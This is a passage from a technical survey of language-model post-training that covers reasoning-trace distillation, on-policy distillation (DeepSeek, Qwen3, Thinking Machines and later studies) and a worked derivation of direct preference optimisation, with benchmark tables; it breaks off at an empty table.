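DeepSeek used the same basic method on a far larger scale. It collected prompts in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and sampled several responses to each prompt, all with a long reasoning trace before the answer. It checked the responses with fixed rules or by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with a reference answer, and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

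This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 more on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set for two to three passes, without any reinforcement learning. The table compares some of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning traces.

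| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1 that scored 74.0 on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within two points of that model, with about a twentieth as many parameters.

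DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It reached only 47.0 on AIME 2024. Early attempts at reinforcement learning with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Perhaps small models rarely discover long, correct lines of reasoning by trial and error but can learn them from examples. But somebody has to train the teacher first, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that progress beyond the best existing models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

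### Which teacher, and how many answers

The OpenThoughts project tested several of these choices separately. For each test, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. In one comparison they changed only the teacher:

| Teacher | Student's average, programming data | Student's average, mathematics data |
|---|---|---|
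| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher even though DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model, leading it by 8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 23 per cent on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. A model's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. Weaker models aren't necessarily better teachers either, since the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was by far the worst. QwQ comes from the same developer as the student, so the student may already assign higher probability to text like QwQ's, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from others.

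A training set can also include several answers to each question. With the dataset size fixed and exact duplicates removed, science data with one, four and sixteen answers per question gave average scores of 35.0, 35.8 and 36.2, differences close to the measurement error. On mathematics, four answers worked best and sixteen came second. New answers to the same questions were therefore worth roughly as much as new questions. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen because it produces many more examples from a limited set of questions, so 31,600 examples need only about 2,000 questions.

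Their finding that filtering answers did not help, mentioned in the previous section, casts doubt on the value of DeepSeek's filter for correctness. They kept half of 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. Choosing the half at random gave an average score of 41.6, while having a GPT model verify the answers gave 40.0. One possible reason is that verification mostly removes answers to the hardest questions, and these answers may teach the most even when the final result is wrong.

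Comparisons between finished models are less reliable than these controlled tests. Guha and colleagues found that their final model beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by about 20 points on GPQA Diamond. But they measured the student's score as 33.2, while DeepSeek reports 49.1. Using DeepSeek's figure would shrink the lead to less than five points.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

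Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied distillation in pretraining, where the alternative is to learn directly from the text. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, with the students matching the teacher's full token probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicted the student's loss to within about 1 per cent:

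$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on held-out text, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The student has $N_S$ parameters and is trained on $D_S$ tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data don't appear, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

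The formula adds the teacher's loss to a second term, the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more text. The factors in front of it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. As an invented example, suppose three teachers have losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1, and the student's gaps are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40. The student's losses are then 2.55, 2.45 and 2.50, so the best teacher produces a worse student than the second best.

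Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat a gap in size as a special case of a gap in how well each model can learn, which also depends on its training. A student with more training text can make use of a better teacher.

Whether distillation pays depends on the data and on who bears the cost of the teacher:

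- If a suitable teacher already exists and the student's budget is limited, distillation gives a lower loss. The budget at which this advantage disappears rises with the student's size.
- With enough text or computation, ordinary training catches up, because the student no longer gains from the teacher's guidance and inherits its errors.
- If the developer has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, ordinary training is better. A teacher that serves many students, or is a product in its own right, can still repay its cost.

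Distillation also requires running the teacher, which takes one forward pass per token. Training the student takes about as much computation per token as three forward passes through the student, so a teacher more than three times the student's size takes more computation to run than the student takes to train.

These laws describe loss on web text, so they apply only loosely to reasoning traces. Distillation has an advantage in post-training because the teacher usually exists already and people have written nothing comparable to DeepSeek's 600,000 traces. The capacity gap might explain why QwQ was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, but Guha and colleagues varied too many properties of the teacher at once to show this.

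### The objection that students copy only style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that students learn to sound like their teacher without becoming as accurate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from a website where users shared them. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving showed no improvement over the base models.

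The student had learned the form of the answers. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the base model did so 13 per cent of the time and the student 81 per cent, close to the 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, went the other way:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
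| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

Like Zhou and colleagues, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, so improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data. They also warned that training a student to copy answers that go beyond its knowledge could teach it to guess.

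The later reasoning results refute the broad version of this claim. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number, so a confident style can't earn marks for a wrong answer. DeepSeek's students and the OpenThoughts models made large gains on such problems by imitation alone. Their data was more focused than casual conversations, and DeepSeek's was nearly 30 times larger. Both sets of data also included the working with each answer. There was already a sign of this in the table, where 6,000 relevant examples closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT.

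The base models had also improved, as the 2023 paper recommended. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, the same reasoning examples did little for an older model with less mathematics in its pretraining. The objection still applies to factual knowledge, which is harder to teach by distillation than how to work through a problem. OpenThoughts' final model gained 45 points on AIME 2025, but its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, fell from 12.7 to 10.2.

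### Errors that compound

Because of teacher forcing, the student learns to continue only text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text that its training data did not cover, which makes further mistakes more likely. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner faces.

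Suppose the student has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers afterwards. A 100-token response then contains about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token response contains about 19, almost four times as many. If the student recovered at once, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. Song and Zheng give the general worst case, in which the harm from small errors grows with the square of the response's length.

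At this rate, fewer than 1 per cent of responses would be free of errors at 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's examples. The distilled models still solve hard problems, so they must often recover from their errors. Their training traces probably help, because a reasoning teacher checks its work, corrects mistakes and tries again, and the student learns to do the same. But the traces only show corrections of the teacher's mistakes, and the student makes others. DAgger (Ross et al., 2011) addresses this by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models.

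## The case for on-policy distillation: correcting the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the training text and the teacher model scores it. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, and gets a score for every token, as in ordinary distillation. Supporters argue that a student learns faster this way than from either method alone.

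### One update, step by step

Thinking Machines built the method on top of ordinary reinforcement learning software:

1. The student samples a response to a prompt, and the software records the probability of each token it drew.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response in a single pass and assigns its own probability to each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's at each token. The difference serves as the token's advantage.
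4. The update raises or lowers each token's probability according to its advantage, as in PPO. The student then samples new responses.

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The table uses the student (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the teacher (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the background section. It shows how each token the student might draw changes the student's three scores.

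| Token drawn | Student's probability | Advantage | Push on the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | +1.099 | +0.88, −0.55, −0.33 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.511 | +0.10, −0.26, +0.15 |
| Third | 0.3 | −1.099 | +0.22, +0.55, −0.77 |
| Weighted average | | −0.365 | +0.29, −0.07, −0.22 |

The average advantage is −0.365, the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the advantage lowers the reverse KL. But a single draw is noisy. When the student draws the second token, the update also raises the third, to which the teacher gives the lowest probability. A negative advantage marks a token as a poor choice without indicating a better one. Song and Zheng add that a token the teacher prefers gets little direct correction if the student gives it very little probability.

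Developers can reduce this noise by comparing the two models on several tokens at each position, or on the whole vocabulary. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that one sampled token worked about as well as the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens, but that using only the most likely token was clearly worse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on DeepSeek's later model, nevertheless describes using the full vocabulary because it makes the gradient estimates more stable.

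### Why grade every token

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a response usually gets one reward. If a long solution ends in a wrong answer, that reward doesn't identify the faulty step. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the response, while the information in a teacher's grades grows with the number of tokens.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a small Qwen model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The correct answer is zero, because the ice melts. A much larger Qwen model gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided reasoning. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens.

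To measure the effect of denser feedback, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 update steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation in total, because it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches. The distillation figures cover only the computation needed to learn a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found.

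### From DAgger to Qwen3

The idea comes from DAgger (2011). Song and Zheng explain that DAgger is theoretically guaranteed to avoid the worst case of compounding errors if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can imitate the expert well in the situations it reaches.

Two methods from 2023 brought the idea to large language models. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over whole responses, so the update for each token also accounts for the text that follows. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) compares the two models one position at a time, and lets the developer choose the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes. The Thinking Machines version is closer to GKD, since it scores each token without considering later ones. Including later tokens is more mathematically correct, but did not improve results in practice.

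Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the result that drew wide attention. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models in two phases, first by SFT on teachers' responses and then by on-policy distillation from its 32- or 235-billion-parameter model. To test the second phase, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had completed the first phase and continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and programming prompts.

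| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on every test in the table with a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours exclude training the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison is most relevant to a developer who already has a strong model and wants a smaller one.

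The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning changed neither figure. But each contest has 30 problems, so each gain is one extra problem, which is weak evidence for the claim.

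### The Thinking Machines replication

In October 2025 Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with public tools. It started from Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts, which scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts with four responses each, raised the score to 70 per cent. The gap between a rank-32 LoRA adapter and full fine-tuning also shrank from 13 to 6 per cent.

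Thinking Machines puts the saving at 9- to 30-fold, compared with reaching 70 per cent by more SFT. The table gives the computation beyond the first 400,000 prompts, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations:

| Route from 60 to 70 per cent | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT, to about two million prompts | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If the teacher's responses already exist, as they did here, SFT takes only the 15 units of compute used to train the student. On-policy distillation takes 1.66 units, including the teacher's grading of new text, which is a ninefold saving. If the developer also has to generate the responses, SFT takes 49 units and the saving is about 30-fold. Grading runs efficiently in parallel, so the ninefold saving is closer to 18-fold in GPU hours.

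This saving is an estimate, because the compute for SFT is extrapolated to two million prompts. The experiment used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better, but the calculation assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Both methods also depend on training on the first 400,000 prompts. Including that compute on both sides reduces the saving for the whole process to between three- and fivefold.

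### How much a single prompt can teach

Thinking Machines then trained the base model on a single mathematics problem, evaluating a limit. After 20 steps with 256 responses each (5,120 in total), the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. Repeating one problem in reinforcement learning often leads a model to memorise the answer. In this experiment, the teacher's probabilities covered thousands of different partial solutions, so the student had much more to learn than one answer.

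Fu, He and colleagues (2026) examined this result in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on either one problem or a set of 17,000. After 300 steps, its average score on three mathematics tests was 68.5 with one problem and 69.8 with the full set. After 1,000 steps, the gap had widened to 68.4 against 72.1. Training on a single problem worked as well when the student never solved it as when it always did.

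To explain this, Fu and colleagues took the partial responses from training on the full problem set and sorted them into 200 clusters, based on the teacher's internal representations. Responses to a single problem covered 71.5 per cent of the clusters. Responses to 16 varied problems covered 98.9 per cent, and training on those 16 matched training on the full set. They conclude that the method has more data than it needs and is limited by how quickly the student learns from the teacher's corrections. The choice of teacher therefore matters more to a developer than the number of prompts.

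### When the teacher cannot help

A student model sometimes learns nothing from a strong teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch in how the two models reason, which they measure by how many of the models' 16 most likely next tokens overlap. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two four-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was Alibaba's finished chat model, and the other was a base model that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The student shared more likely tokens with the trained base model at the start and learned more from it. The student taught by that model stayed ahead even after the overlap with the two teachers had become equal.

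The remedy is to begin with off-policy distillation. On-policy distillation from the chat model worked much better when the student was first trained on 200,000 responses written by that same model. The two phases of the Qwen3 recipe therefore complement each other, since SFT introduces tokens the student would not have sampled and on-policy training refines the choice among them. Wording the prompts as they were in the teacher's training also helped.

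The teacher must also have something new to teach the student. DeepSeek had trained its distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same data, and the smaller model did not improve at all when the larger one was its teacher. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the smaller model with additional reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to it, even though JustRL-1.5B scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model.

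Li, Zuo and colleagues then made JustRL the student. Distilling from either DeepSeek model returned it to roughly its performance before reinforcement learning. Presumably the two DeepSeek models had learned nearly the same preferences from their shared data, and the larger one applied them more accurately. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore as poor a guide to how well it teaches here as it was in the OpenThoughts experiments.

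The third difficulty is the length of responses. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. A teacher that can barely improve on the student's continuation is unlikely to grade the next tokens well. Training worked best with a limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per response. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000 it became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 the instability began at the ends of responses and spread towards their beginnings.

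On-policy distillation can work poorly even on short tasks when the teacher is much stronger than the student. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, report that a weak student scored 35.1 per cent on school mathematics after on-policy distillation, compared with 30.7 per cent after SFT, but solved only 22.9 per cent of programming problems, compared with 26.9 per cent after SFT. Blending the teacher's probabilities with the student's own, to keep the target from being too far from the student's predictions, gave 39.9 per cent on mathematics and 29.0 per cent on programming. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learning logic puzzles from an 8-billion-parameter teacher improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training.

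### Where the teacher's advantage lies

A failed distillation run may mean that the teacher's corrections are useless or that the student didn't learn from them. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, separate the two possibilities by correcting a student while it writes, without training it. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, and its four-billion-parameter teacher ranked different next tokens first at 14 per cent of positions. At some of these positions, they replaced the student's token with the teacher's top-ranked one and let the student continue from there.

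| Corrections per response, at random disagreements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| About 23 | 36.1 |
| About 103 | 52.0 |
| About 408 | 74.5 |
| Teacher alone | 76.9 |

The student thus came close to the teacher's accuracy while still writing most of the tokens. A single correction raised the success rate on a selection of failed responses only from 9.9 to 11.3 per cent. With about 25 corrections, choosing the positions where the two distributions differed most gave 18 points more than choosing at random.

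The student gained only part of this advantage from training. By the end it agreed with the teacher at 35.5 per cent of the points where they had originally disagreed, but new disagreements had appeared, equal to 12.9 per cent of the original number. Across several pairs of models, closer agreement did not reliably improve accuracy. Li, Hou and colleagues suspect that training fixes some choices while making others less stable.

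Their loss compared only the student's 16 most likely tokens. Training resolved 14.6 per cent of disagreements when the teacher's most likely token was not among those 16, and 37.0 per cent when it was. DeepSeek's full-vocabulary version may do better in the first case, although the number of tokens compared made little difference when JustRL was the teacher and the student was the model JustRL had been trained from.

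The teacher's grades are also more useful on the student's wrong responses than on its right ones. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues estimated the update that would most increase the student's chance of success and compared it with the update from distillation. The two agreed much better on wrong responses. On right ones, the student needed little help and the teacher's signal was noisy.

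### Teaching the strongest model

Whoever has the strongest model has no stronger teacher for it. Many developers in 2026 work around this by making several copies of one model, training each by reinforcement learning in a field such as mathematics or programming, and then distilling these specialists into a single student. Each specialist grades the student's responses in its own field.

*DeepSeek-V4* and *InfiX-V1* (2026) each describe more than ten such teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. These twelve don't all fit on the accelerators at once, so the software keeps copies in ordinary memory and swaps in the one it needs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines one expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with another in helpfulness, safety and conversation. Fu and colleagues also list MiMo, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the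 models trained with on-policy distillation, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

Agents need special handling because their tasks are long. For InfiX-V1, the developers replay a recorded history of actions and tool results and have the student write only the next turn. This keeps the student's text short and needs no live environment, but the student did not produce the history, so it is only partly trained on its own attempts.

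When specialists have stayed close to their common starting point, averaging their weights or fine-tuning on their answers recovers most of their gains. On-policy distillation matters more when they have diverged. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a recipe built around it recovered 97.0 per cent of the average gain of six such specialists, compared with 79.8 per cent for the best earlier method and 42.3 per cent for the best weight-averaging method.

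In self-distillation, a copy of the student acts as the teacher, with extra information. For example, the student might see only a mathematics problem while the copy also sees the worked solution. The copy can identify which of the student's steps lead towards the answer, and its probabilities serve as the grades. The student learns to do without the extra information, which it won't have in use. According to Song and Zheng, OPSD gives the teacher a solution, SDFT a demonstration and SDPO feedback on the student's attempt. Armandpour and colleagues found that the best extra information depends on both the student's ability and the task, so a developer has to test the choice each time.

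A weaker model can teach as well, but not by plain imitation. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3 on AIME 2024, to teach a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 56.7. Ordinary on-policy distillation dragged the student down to about 50. Their alternative rewards each token by how much reinforcement learning had changed its probability in the small model:

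$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 in the small model, and the strong student already gives it 0.6. Ordinary distillation assigns an advantage of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 and makes the token less likely. The new rule assigns log(0.4/0.2) = +0.693 and makes it more likely. A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point.

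With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 56.7 to 63.1, and Qwen3-4B's from 72.5 to 77.6. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 48.3 to 58.3 in about four hours on eight A100 processors, not counting the earlier training of the small model. Feng and colleagues justify the rule with the same mathematical link between rewards and probability ratios that underlies DPO.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply a similar difference to the scores before the softmax. They add it to the scores of the student's own starting model, which gives an artificial teacher:

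$$\pi_{\text{teacher}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ come from a better and a worse small model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With starting scores of 2, 1 and 0, differences $z^{+} - z^{-}$ of −1, +1 and 0, and $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 1, 2 and 0. The second token is now the teacher's most likely token, with a probability of 0.665.

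Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, which averaged 17.0 on four sets of contest mathematics. Using a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, they raised the student's average to 51.8. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 46.5, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 after reinforcement learning. That model was smaller than the student but already far better at mathematics. In a stricter test, they used untrained models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 14.9 and 1.7, and the student still improved to 23.0. No student in these experiments had more than eight billion parameters, so it remains unclear how much small models could teach a frontier model.

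## The case for DPO: learning from preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on judgements about which of two answers is better, so unlike distillation it needs no teacher. RLHF uses the same judgements to train a reward model, then runs reinforcement learning against it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a developer can aim for the same optimum by training the policy directly on the preference pairs with a simple classification loss.

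### From a reward to the best policy

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective in the background section, the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose one already knows the reward of every response. The best policy is then:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

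The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by the sum of these products, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. The table shows this calculation for a prompt with three possible responses and $\beta = 1$. The products add up to $Z = 3.776$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Optimal probability | $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
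|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In the example, the maximum is 1.329, which is an expected reward of 1.534 minus a penalty of 0.205.

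The formula can't practically be used to compute the best policy for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum by using the second equation, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. The table's last column shows the first term of that equation. Each entry is below the true reward by $\beta \log Z = 1.329$, which is the same for every response to a prompt.

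Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the chosen response $y_w$ removes $\beta \log Z(x)$. For B against A, the difference is 0.671 − (−0.329) = 1, which equals the true difference, so the model predicts that people prefer B 73.1 per cent of the time.

It remains to replace the unknown optimum with the policy in training and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preference. If $\Delta(y)$ is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, the loss is:

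$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the reward-model loss from the background section with a different expression for the score. The normalising sum also cancels for rankings of more than two responses.

### Where the reward model went

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor the value model used in PPO. It uses only the policy and the reference model, and the policy generates no text during training.

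But the loss still fits a reward to the preferences. This implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and after training it can score any response, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The rule Feng and colleagues used to teach a strong model with a weak one, described in the previous section, is this implicit reward applied token by token.

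Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality in principle. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. They also link the cancelled sum to the difficulty of PPO. The sum acts as a baseline in reinforcement learning. Without it, the gradients can be very noisy, but it is hard to estimate with a value model.

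### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the two responses in a preference pair have these log-probabilities:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −8 | −6 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −9 | −10 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3. The sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.574 for the correct order, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was 0.693.

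The gradient shows what the next step does:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight in front of it, $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$, is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, down from 0.5 at the start. The weight would be 0.881 at a margin of −2 and 0.119 at a margin of +2, so a pair in the wrong order gets a strong push, while a pair already in the right order by a wide margin gets hardly any.

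This weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a loss called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. Training on this loss can lower the rejected response's log-probability without limit, and on summarisation the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

The margin depends only on the difference between the two changes. Log-probabilities of −9 and −13 would also give 0.3, even though the chosen response would then be less likely than before training. The later section on stability discusses this problem.

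### What beta and the reference model do

In the DPO loss, $\beta$ converts changes in log-probability into reward. If people prefer the chosen response 88.1 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 2. To match that reward gap, the policy has to widen the log-probability gap between the two responses by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

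However, the DPO loss has no separate KL term. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before training reaches it. They consider this one reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

The loss measures change relative to the reference model. Under that model, a long chosen response might have a log-probability of −120 and a short rejected one −40. Most of this gap may come from length. A loss that compared the raw log-probabilities would treat the pair as badly misordered and push the policy very hard to correct it. If the policy moves the two values to −118 and −41, DPO computes a margin of 0.3, the same as in the worked pair. Some later losses use no reference model and have to handle length in another way.

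### The procedure

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on good answers and freezes a copy as the reference model.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and people or another model judge which is better.
3. The policy and the reference model each read both responses and add up the log-probabilities of their tokens. The reference values never change, so one can compute them once in advance.
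4. The optimiser lowers the DPO loss, usually over a single pass or a few passes through the data.

The DPO loss takes about ten lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation. Some recent work still uses their default $\beta$ of 0.1, including *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026).

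Developers often want to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, so that the reference is closer to the text in the dataset.

### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments used models of up to six billion parameters, which was small for the time. In the cleanest test, GPT-2 Large had to continue the first few words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the experimenters could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of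 divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward, so at least part of PPO's disadvantage came from optimisation rather than a faulty reward model.

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared the output of a six-billion-parameter model with summaries written by people:

| Test | DPO win rate (%) | PPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
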